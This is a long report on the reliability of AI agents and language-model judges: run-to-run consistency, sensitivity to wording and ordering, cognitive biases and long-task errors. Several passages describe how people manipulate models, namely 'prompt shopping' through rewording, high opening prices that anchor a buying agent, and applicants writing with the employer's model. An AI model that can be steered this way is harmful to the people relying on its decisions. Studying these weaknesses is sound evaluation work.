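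Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, those scores mean that two runs of the same task ended differently about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% of the time for the most consistent. An early version of the study reported lower scores because its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake.

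An agent can be highly consistent by failing repeatedly. The least accurate agent on the list succeeded in only 16.7% of its attempts but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it failed most tasks on every attempt.

One of the study's more surprising results is that small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. That is plausible, and agents did vary more in the order of their steps than in the kinds of steps they took. But small models also fail more often, and a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing large and small models with similar success rates.

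Other aspects of reliability improved more clearly. Newer models broke fewer of the tests' rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. The newer models were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence.

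Good calibration would let an employer send doubtful cases to a person, but only if the agent is less confident about the tasks it gets wrong. On GAIA, agents had not clearly improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models were worse at it. On τ-bench, every agent was still badly overconfident. For most, stated confidence gave no indication of which tasks had gone wrong, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

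The researchers acknowledge several limitations. They used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of work, and ran each with one set of supporting software, although different software could make the same model more or less consistent. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether agents had broken rules. Their choice of measures and how to combine them was partly subjective. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they are in normal use, where developers often choose a higher temperature to get better answers.

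### The same request in other words

Two customers with the same problem will rarely describe it in the same words, so Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of every task in the style of hurried users, with typing mistakes, abbreviations and missing capitals. For example, a formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

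They then divided each agent's success rate on the reworded tasks by its success rate on the originals. According to Princeton's tracker, the ratio ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. Most of the leading models' success rates fell only a little on τ-bench, but several fell considerably on GAIA. The researchers say this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, while an agent on the open web may respond to a slightly different question with an entirely different search.

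Most agents coped better with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out or returned an error, than with reworded tasks. An employer who tests an agent with one carefully written instruction may therefore overestimate how well it will do with real customers. But some of the reworded tasks may have been harder for anyone to understand, because of a careless abbreviation for example, and the study did not give them to people to check.

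### Agents that operate a computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office programs and browsers. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but solved about 36% in all ten.

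To look for the source of the variation, the researchers removed chance from the choice of words in three smaller models and applied the correction for batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen-3VL-8B.

With these settings, an identical screen should always lead to an identical action. Qwen, however, succeeded in 29.3% of single runs but completed only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer the model was using, for example a window that opened a moment later. In another experiment, cosmetic changes to the screen reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, but that difference could have been due to chance.

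Unclear instructions were another cause. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what the scoring program would check, the rate of success in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. In some of the original failures, the agent had probably read the instruction in a reasonable way that the scoring program did not accept. People given the same vague instruction might well have disagreed about what it meant too.

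### Financial decisions, replayed

A benchmark score shows whether an agent succeeded, but a bank may also need to know whether the agent would make the same decision again, and for the same reasons. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, built the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness to test this. The agents handled two kinds of invented cases. In one, they chose whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate an alert about a suspicious payment. In the other, they chose whether to repair an error in financial data, set the record aside or pass it to a person.

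The study covers 2,957 runs. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which every run agreed.

| Model | Runs per case | Same decision, alerts | Same decision, data errors | Same order of tools, alerts | Same order of tools, data errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 84 | 92 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 94 | 66 | 70 |
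| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 84 | 44 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 64 | 44 | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision every time on 84% of the data errors but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case with a negative share price, it set the record aside in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one, a difference that someone looking only at the decisions would have missed.

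The table does not rank the models fairly. The more often researchers repeat a case, the more likely they are to see a disagreement. An agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will make the same decision in every run on 73% of cases over three runs, but on only 43% over eight. That makes the small Qwen model's record more impressive. But Qwen ran at temperature zero and the Claude models did not, because the software left the setting out of its requests to Claude, although its logs recorded a zero. When the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, so some of the matching decisions may not have been the agent's.

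Khatchadourian repeated the experiment in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, this time also comparing what the agents typed into each tool. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs of a case agreed with the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path in every detail. The agreement on decisions looks better than in the table because it is measured by runs instead of cases. With three runs per case, it means Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision on up to 17% of cases, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.

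### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models still vary from run to run on realistic work, though by very different amounts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each auditing task eight times, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran each task in customer-management software three times. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), language models answered each question four times.

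| Work | Model | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Auditing, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Customer management, 3 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| Exam questions, 4 runs | Gemini 4 Neon | 96.9% | 96.0% |

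In the auditing results, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks, failed all eight on 13%, and had mixed results on the remaining 43%. With the same 69% chance of passing each task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of them. It was therefore dependable on many tasks, but the outcome was uncertain on almost as many. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 63% of the tasks.

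A newer model isn't necessarily more consistent. In the same auditing test, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both had an average success rate of 44%, but Sol passed all eight runs on 18% of the tasks and Astra on 13%. The ranking of models by consistency also changes from one kind of work to another, so a buyer would have to test them on its own work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar software, GPT-6 Astra was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5. Astra fully solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus, although Opus solved more tasks at least once (47 compared with 36).

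A stable average can hide this variation. Of the models in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score from one run to the next, even though its results on individual tasks varied the most. Its gains on some tasks cancelled its losses on others. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 of the 555 customer-management tasks in both its second and third rounds, but 30 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a stable total even though some requests that had succeeded before now failed.

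A single successful run can also overstate an agent's reliability. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote programs for engineering simulations. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) was 96.5%, but its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) was only 77.1%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five.

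An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, so inconsistency might disappear as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be true of a perfect agent, but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep moving to harder ones. Gemini 4 Neon's exam results support the argument for improvement, because a model that is right 96.9% of the time has little room to vary. But on a broader test with families of related questions, its score for getting all the questions in a family right fell to 86.8%.

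### Does it matter if the route varies?

Two competent accountants may check the same accounts in a different order without anyone calling them unreliable. By the same reasoning, an agent can vary its steps without harm as long as it reaches the right result. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree. They note that an agent with several strategies may cope better with obstacles, and that someone who wants ideas from an agent will not want the same ones every time. They suggest leaving the consistency of the agent's steps out of the overall score where variety is useful.

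This is a good reason not to worry about every difference in the order of tools, but it does not explain the failures. Li and colleagues checked only the final state of the company's records and, for a few tasks, the agent's reply to the customer, so any valid route counted as a success. Claude Opus 5 still fell from 66.5% in single runs to 47.5% when it had to succeed in all twenty runs of a task.

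Some differences in how an agent does a task matter more than others. In Yagubyan's office tasks, agents that changed the wording of a search or the format of a date were no more likely to fail. But when agents varied which tools they used, or in what order, 61.2% of runs were correct, compared with 90.2% when the sequence of tools was steady. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which required agents to use certain tools, and difficult tasks may have caused both the variation and the failures.

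The steps an agent takes also matter when an organisation has to justify its decisions. If a bank promises to check every customer against a sanctions list and its agent skips the check, the bank has broken its promise, even if the customer turns out to be harmless. Testing for consistency won't reveal this if the agent skips the check every time.

### The missing human comparison

None of these benchmarks includes a matched test in which people repeat the same tasks. GAIA includes a human success rate, typically above 90%, but that figure measures whether people can find the answer, not whether the same person would find it again. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether an agent is more or less consistent than an individual human worker on this kind of work.

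The audits of underwriters and judges measured how far different people disagreed about a price or a prison term, so they don't show how often one person would decide the same case differently a second time. A 55% difference between two prices also can't be compared directly with an 8% chance that an agent's second run ends differently. A fair test would give the same files to agents and employees, then give the employees some of the files again weeks later.

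## Do irrelevant details change the decision?

An employer can measure how noisy an agent is by giving it the same file twice, but this test doesn't show whether the order or wording of the facts affects the decision. An agent could repeat its decision on every file even if many of those decisions would have been different had the same facts been reordered or reworded.

To test for this, researchers change one detail that should not matter, keep everything else the same and count the decisions that change. (Paired-name audits of employers use the same method.) Because a model's answers vary anyway, researchers also need to know how many decisions change when they alter nothing. The effect of the detail is then

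effect = agreement after the change − agreement on repetition

If an agent makes the same decision on 95% of files when it gets the same request twice, but on only 85% when someone rewords the request, the rewording has lowered its consistency by 10 percentage points.

Most experiments of this kind test a model with single questions and do not follow an agent through a long task. Their results still matter for agents, which have to compare options or read ordered lists of search results many times in one task.

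### Rewording a legal question

Some American judges have begun to ask language models what ordinary people understand by a word in a contract or a law. The federal judge Kevin Newsom did so with "landscaping", in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2025) tested this practice with five questions of legal interpretation, each worded in 2,000 ways, and found that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

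Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts that result and uses it to promote a rival product, Arbitrus. Its makers report that Arbitrus gave the same answer to every rewording in a smaller version of Choi's test, and they argue that consistency matters most in a judge. However, a program that answered "covered" to every insurance question would do equally well on such a test.

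In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes based on real contracts. When the plainest wording of the question asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

The researchers then asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some changes were tiny, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". In other versions, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or listed the two answers as options A and B. They tested 15 models on 138 disputes, and the model reached the same conclusion all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations.

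That figure overstates the models' inconsistency. In one wording, the model had to say whether it *disagreed* that the policyholder was *not* covered, which would confuse many people too. Four of the nine wordings produced two thirds of the dissenting answers. Without those four, the models were unanimous in 33% of cases, which is still low for a question with two possible answers. GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes.

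Most of the 15 models were also small or had little training beyond learning from text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because some lawyers had argued that the amount of text a model is trained on makes it a reliable guide to what words ordinarily mean. The results are good evidence against that argument but weak evidence about the products on sale in 2026. They do point to a danger with any model that is sensitive to wording, which is that a party to a dispute can keep rewording the question until the model gives the answer that suits them. The researchers call this "prompt shopping".

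### Rewording instructions to newer models

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models, including several from 2026, on evaluating texts, a task companies already give them. The models decided whether statements were true, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the more relevant of two passages or the better of two answers. Each of the 880 items came with two instructions that differed only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

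The researchers also gave each model the same instruction twice, so their results separate the effect of the wording from random variation. The table shows how often six of the models repeated their own answers.

| Model | True or false, same wording | True or false, reworded | Rating from 1 to 5, same wording | Rating from 1 to 5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
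| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% | 99.2% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |

Llama 3 8B gave each summary the same rating both times when the instruction was repeated exactly, but changed a third of its ratings when the instruction was reworded. Rewording lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's consistency by only about two points, but that is because the model already changed a quarter of its ratings when the instruction stayed the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't draw conclusions from cases in which a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

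Averaged over the remaining cases, the loss from rewording was about 18 points on ratings, 6 on true-or-false questions, 5 on choices between answers and 3 on choices between passages. Seven of the 25 models came from one vendor and may share the same weaknesses. After allowing for this, the researchers were confident of a loss above two points only on ratings and true-or-false questions. Ratings remained the least stable task even when the researchers reduced the scale to two levels, so the instability is not only due to small shifts, such as from 3 to 4, that would leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged. An employer who asks an agent to score applicants from 1 to 5 is therefore using it for a type of task it does less consistently.

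Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that no independent reader checked whether each pair of instructions called for the same judgement. If "coherent" and "well organised" mean slightly different things, some of the changed ratings were reasonable.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) raises a broader objection, that apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how researchers score the models rather than from the models themselves. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues' summary, many tests read the answer from the probabilities of particular words or accept only an exact wording, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as an error. This is a reasonable worry about the insurance study, which took its answers from the probabilities of the model's first word, although Purushothama and colleagues compared that method with reading the full responses and found the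 probabilities more dependable. It is less of a problem for *JudgeSense*, where the models could give only a few short answers. Hua and colleagues found that scores became steadier when another language model did the marking, but that solution depends on the marker being steady too.

### Which option comes first

Burgess's count of favourable factors in a parolee's record gives the same total in any order, but a language model's choice between two applicants may depend on which one comes first. The model processes text in sequence, so the first applicant's details can affect how it reads the second's, but not the reverse. Models also tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle.

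Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured how much the order of two summaries affects which one a model prefers. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then asked four models to choose the better summary from every possible pair. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed. If a model chose the summary shown first both times, or the one shown second both times, it was choosing by position rather than content.

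This happened with 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model and on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

| Model | Article first: chose 1st position twice | Article first: chose 2nd position twice | Article last: chose 1st position twice | Article last: chose 2nd position twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
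| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

A model that chose at random would pick the same position twice for half of the pairs, split evenly between first and second. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 also picked the same position twice for about half of the pairs, but it was almost always the first position. Noise can't explain this imbalance, though it probably explains some of the changes in models that reason before answering, since their answers varied a little even between identical requests.

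The favoured position was usually the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 preferred the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them, so a company can't test a model in one layout and rely on the same correction in another.

Other studies confirm that the favoured position can change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model chose the second position both times for 273 pairs and the first position both times for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more extreme, at 794 pairs to 1, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only a mild preference. Small models can be very unreliable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order produced conflicting judgements for 76% of pairs with Llama 3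 8B, compared with 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The order of the instructions can matter as well as the order of the candidates. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models scored answers against a list of criteria, and reordering the list changed which answer came top in 15% to 41% of cases. Adding an option that a model almost never uses can also have an effect. When Zarei and colleagues allowed the models to call two summaries equal, DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its answer depended on the order of the summaries in 70% of pairs, up from 53%.

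Order may decide only the close calls. All the summaries in the *Guardian* experiment were competent and, by design, almost equal in length, and Zarei and colleagues think position acts as a tie-breaker when a model can't distinguish the texts by quality. The evidence for this is indirect, since the pairs on which the models' choices changed with the order were barely more alike than the others. It makes no difference to a reader which of two equally good summaries wins, but in hiring, close calls are often the decisions that matter. If two equally qualified applicants are competing for the last interview, the order of their files shouldn't decide who gets it.

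People can be unstable in this way too. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which human assessors gave inconsistent scores to identical summaries. But their own study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have changed fewer decisions than the models did.

### Anchoring, framing and inaction

Psychologists have spent half a century documenting how irrelevant details change people's decisions, and researchers now test language models for the same cognitive biases. Three of these biases matter especially for office work.

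**Anchoring** is the tendency to make an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who reads that 130,000 people used Florida's interstate highways last year and then estimates the state's population. An answer in the hundreds of thousands shows anchoring, because more than 20 million people live there.

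**Framing** means that the way options are described affects the choice between them. In another example, a patient can choose a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate or one with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better but has the higher mortality rate, 17%.

**Omission bias** is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. An agent with this bias might leave a doubtful payment frozen even when the delay would hurt the customer more than a mistaken release would hurt the bank.

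Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for eight biases. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios, which the researchers turned into thousands of variants by changing details such as numbers and occupations. From about 2.8 million responses, they calculated how often each model gave the answer that the bias predicts. The average rate ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

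The study counted biased answers without comparing them with answers to a neutral version of the question, so these percentages don't show how often an irrelevant detail changed a decision. A model that guessed at random would also have given many "biased" answers, which probably explains part of the high figure for the smallest models. The comparison between biases is more informative. Models rarely showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but many did badly on framing. Gemma 2 9B gave the biased answer to 84% of the framing questions and o4-mini to only 6%.

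Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used neutral versions as a control. The study gave seven models 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every decision came in a version with the irrelevant detail and a version without it, and the models answered each version ten times on a numbered scale. For a scale with *n* options, the bias score is

*s* = *k* × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (*n* − 1)

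where *k* is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means the model moved in the direction that people do. Suppose the scale has 11 options and a high number in the text raises a model's average answer from option 5 to option 6.6. The score is then 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

That is almost exactly the average score for anchoring, 0.163. All seven models (two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3) moved towards the irrelevant number, as people do. The average score for framing was −0.336. The description affected the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's, and the effect was about twice as large as in the anchoring scenarios.

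All seven models would have passed an audit that checked only for the human framing bias, because their bias was in the opposite direction. Three other biases were also reversed in every model, including loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. But the results for those three varied too much between scenarios for Kraishan to be sure of them.

These results come from only five scenarios per bias, and they conflict with earlier research on the same collection of scenarios, which found biases in the human direction. Kraishan suggests that newer models and a different scoring method may explain the conflict. Accidentally reversing a scale would also make every model appear biased in the opposite direction from humans, so the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

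*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared how models including GPT-4o and samples of Americans responded to moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction) than the people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", which the people were not, so their advice on the same dilemma depended on how the question was worded. They tended to advise against acting when asked whether to act, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain.

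### A high opening price

An agent that buys supplies or settles claims will meet people who use anchoring on purpose. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* by having one model sell and another buy 161 items from online classified advertisements. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In others, they also warned the buyer about the tactic.

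In one example, two GPT-4o agents negotiated the price of an apartment. The seller hoped to get $2,550 and the buyer hoped to pay $1,530. When the seller opened at $2,550, they settled on $2,150. When it opened $200 higher, at $2,750, they settled $300 higher, at $2,450.

The table shows the average increase in the final price as a percentage of the gap between the two sides' target prices, calculated from the study's results. If the targets are $1,000 apart, 26% means the buyer paid $260 more on average.

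| Buyer | Seller | Increase, buyer not warned | Increase, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 29% | 15% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 28% | 14% |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 32B | 18% | 0% |

A warning helped every buyer but fully protected only QwQ. The buyers also judged their own results poorly. The researchers read 50 pairs of negotiations closely, and in 32 of them GPT-4o was more satisfied after the high opening offer, although it had usually paid more. They think that bringing the seller down from a high price made the deal look like a success, and people make the same mistake.

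This experiment measures anchoring less cleanly than the management scenarios do because an opening price, unlike a random number, can carry information about what the seller will accept. The instruction also changed the seller's behaviour, and a seller that starts high may concede less. The results do show that a supplier could raise the price an agent pays with a tactic that costs nothing, and that telling the agent about the tactic would often not stop it from working.

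### Text that a model might have written

Many job applicants now use a language model to write their applications, and many employers use one to read them. This matters because models seem to rate text higher when it resembles their own output.

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between consumer products, scientific papers and films. A person had described one option and a language model had described the other. The models tended to choose the option that a model had described. Machine-written descriptions might simply be better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, and people's preference for those descriptions was weaker. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that models including GPT-4o favoured résumés they had written themselves over those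 written by people, even when the content was of comparable quality.

One explanation is familiarity. A model can calculate how predictable a text is from the probability *p*ᵢ that it would have given to each of the text's *N* words. The usual measure is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

A text's perplexity is 4 if the model would have given each word a probability of one in four, and 20 if it would have given each word one in twenty. A model's own writing has low perplexity because the model tends to generate words it rates as probable. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises research in which models favoured low-perplexity text, including text they had not written. An unusual but accurate sentence could therefore count against an applicant's letter.

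The bias does not always appear. In the *Guardian* experiment, GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and evaluated summaries, and Zarei and colleagues found that it did not favour its own summaries any more than the other evaluators did.

Human recruiters may also prefer polished writing, or writing that resembles their own, but they haven't written any of the applications they read, whereas a model may have written many of them. Recruiters' tastes also differ, so an applicant whose style one recruiter dislikes may do better with another. A model applies the same preference to every application, and applicants can exploit this by using the same model as the employer. Applicants who write their own applications, or who can't afford the better models, are then at a disadvantage unrelated to the job.

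### Do models inherit these biases or remember them?

The obvious explanation for cognitive bias in language models is that they learn to imitate human writing, including its errors of judgement. If that were the whole explanation, their biases should run in the same direction as people's and get stronger as models become better imitators.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that this is true of only some questions. They ran classic psychology experiments on older and newer models from four companies. Some questions are about preferences. For example, people given $1,000 usually prefer a further $500 for certain to a 50% chance of another $1,000. People given $2,000 usually prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. The possible final sums are the same in both cases, so it is inconsistent to play safe in one and gamble in the other.

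On questions like these, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, such as how to judge a probability, more advanced models answered less like people and were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Models may have inherited human preferences from the text they were trained on, but that does not explain why models that imitate human text better stopped making human errors about probability.

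A more sceptical explanation is that the experiments measure memory. Many textbooks print the classic scenarios together with their results, so a model may be repeating either the famous human answer or the correct one. Memory could explain a perfect score on ten well-known probability questions.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested directly whether models were relying on memory. The original anchoring experiment showed people a number from a rigged wheel of fortune, either 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Valencia-Clavijo replaced the African countries with other groups, such as French-speaking ones, and the two numbers with other pairs equally far apart. Most of the models' estimates still moved towards the number they were shown. The six models were small and old, the largest being Llama 2 7B. The new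 questions kept the original wording, so a model could still have recognised the pattern, but it could not have remembered the answers because nobody had published any.

The reversed framing effect fits neither explanation. A model that had inherited the human bias or remembered the human result would have shifted in the same direction as people, and one that remembered the correct answer would not have shifted at all. Kraishan suggests that developers have trained newer models so hard to give rational answers that the models overcorrect. Bini and colleagues, explaining the opposite result, suspect that training on human feedback made advanced models' preferences more like people's. Neither study tested its suggestion. But Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the preferences for inaction and for answering "no"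 probably came from that training and not from human text.

The order effects and the preference for predictable text have less to do with human psychology, so a checklist of known human errors will miss them. A company that wants to audit an agent has to vary the details of its own cases and see whether the agent's decisions change.

### What longer reasoning fixes

Psychologists often attribute people's cognitive biases to quick, intuitive judgement, which careful thought can sometimes correct. If reasoning models worked the same way, an employer could get less biased decisions by paying for more reasoning.

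Kraishan asked models to reason for different lengths of time and found that longer reasoning did not reduce bias. Models that reasoned were also no less biased than closely related models that did not. Claude Haiku 4.5's average reasoning rose from zero to about 620 word pieces, and the overall size of its biases stayed the same. The other models provide a weaker test because the length of their reasoning hardly changed with the limit. GPT-5.1 produced about 117 word pieces whether it was allowed 1,000 or 8,000. The study therefore can't rule out that reasoning for much longer than these models did would reduce bias.

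An instruction to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, which no amount of reasoning had done. But the reduction was only 0.015 on a score of 0.163, and could have been due to chance.

In other experiments, the benefits depended on the bias and the model. Knipper and colleagues report that framing affected reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 less than other models of similar size, but that the reasoning models had no comparable advantage on the other biases. In the price negotiations, QwQ lost less to a high opening offer than Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. The reasoning model o1 got lower prices than GPT-4o in every condition, but without a warning, the high opening offer cost o1 as much as it cost GPT-4o.

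Reasoning does not reliably remove order effects either. Zarei and colleagues had models write an analysis of each summary before choosing between them on particular qualities, such as fluency. When the models had to pick a winner, writing the analysis made their choices less dependent on order in five of eight settings and more dependent in the other three. The share of pairs in which order changed the choice fell from 82% to 63% for GPT-4o-mini in one layout, but rose from 33% to 41% for GPT-OSS-120b.

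These results make more sense if reasoning mainly helps with errors that a model can check. In the example of the two surgeons, a model that works through the problem can subtract 83 from 100 and see that the better-sounding surgeon has the higher death rate. A model can also calculate the answers to the probability questions. But it can't calculate what it would have estimated if it had never seen the irrelevant number, or which applicant it would have preferred if the files had come in the other order. An employer can find that out only by running the case again without the number, or with the files reversed.

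## Does performance fall during long work?

Cognition advertised its agent Devin as "tireless". AI agents don't get tired, but tiredness is only one of several reasons people do worse on long jobs. A long job also gives more chances to make mistakes, and the work already done can make the next part harder. Both problems can also affect AI agents.

### Three meanings of fatigue

The advertisers are right that an agent's performance doesn't fall over a series of separate short tasks, because a language model doesn't change while people use it. If an agent assesses a thousand job applications and the software starts it afresh for each one, it will assess the last the same way as the first, apart from the variation between any two runs.

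A long task can fail without any decline in the work. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 steps at 99% accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that an agent can finish with a chosen probability *s*:

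*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The agent in the first row fails most hundred-step tasks even though it is as likely to get the hundredth step right as the first. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. Real agents can do better than the table suggests because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

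The nearest counterpart to human fatigue in AI agents is an error rate that rises as they work through a long task. To detect it, researchers have to score each step separately and compare late steps with early ones.

### A record that keeps growing

At every step, an agent's model rereads the record of the task so far, including its own earlier answers. As the record gets longer, relevant facts become harder for the model to find.

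Researchers have tested the effect of length by keeping a question the same and adding text around it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises several such experiments, in which accuracy fell as the input grew and when it contained irrelevant sentences. In one, by Du and colleagues (2025), accuracy fell even when the extra text was blank space or hidden from the model. A long record can therefore reduce accuracy even if nothing in it is wrong or distracting.

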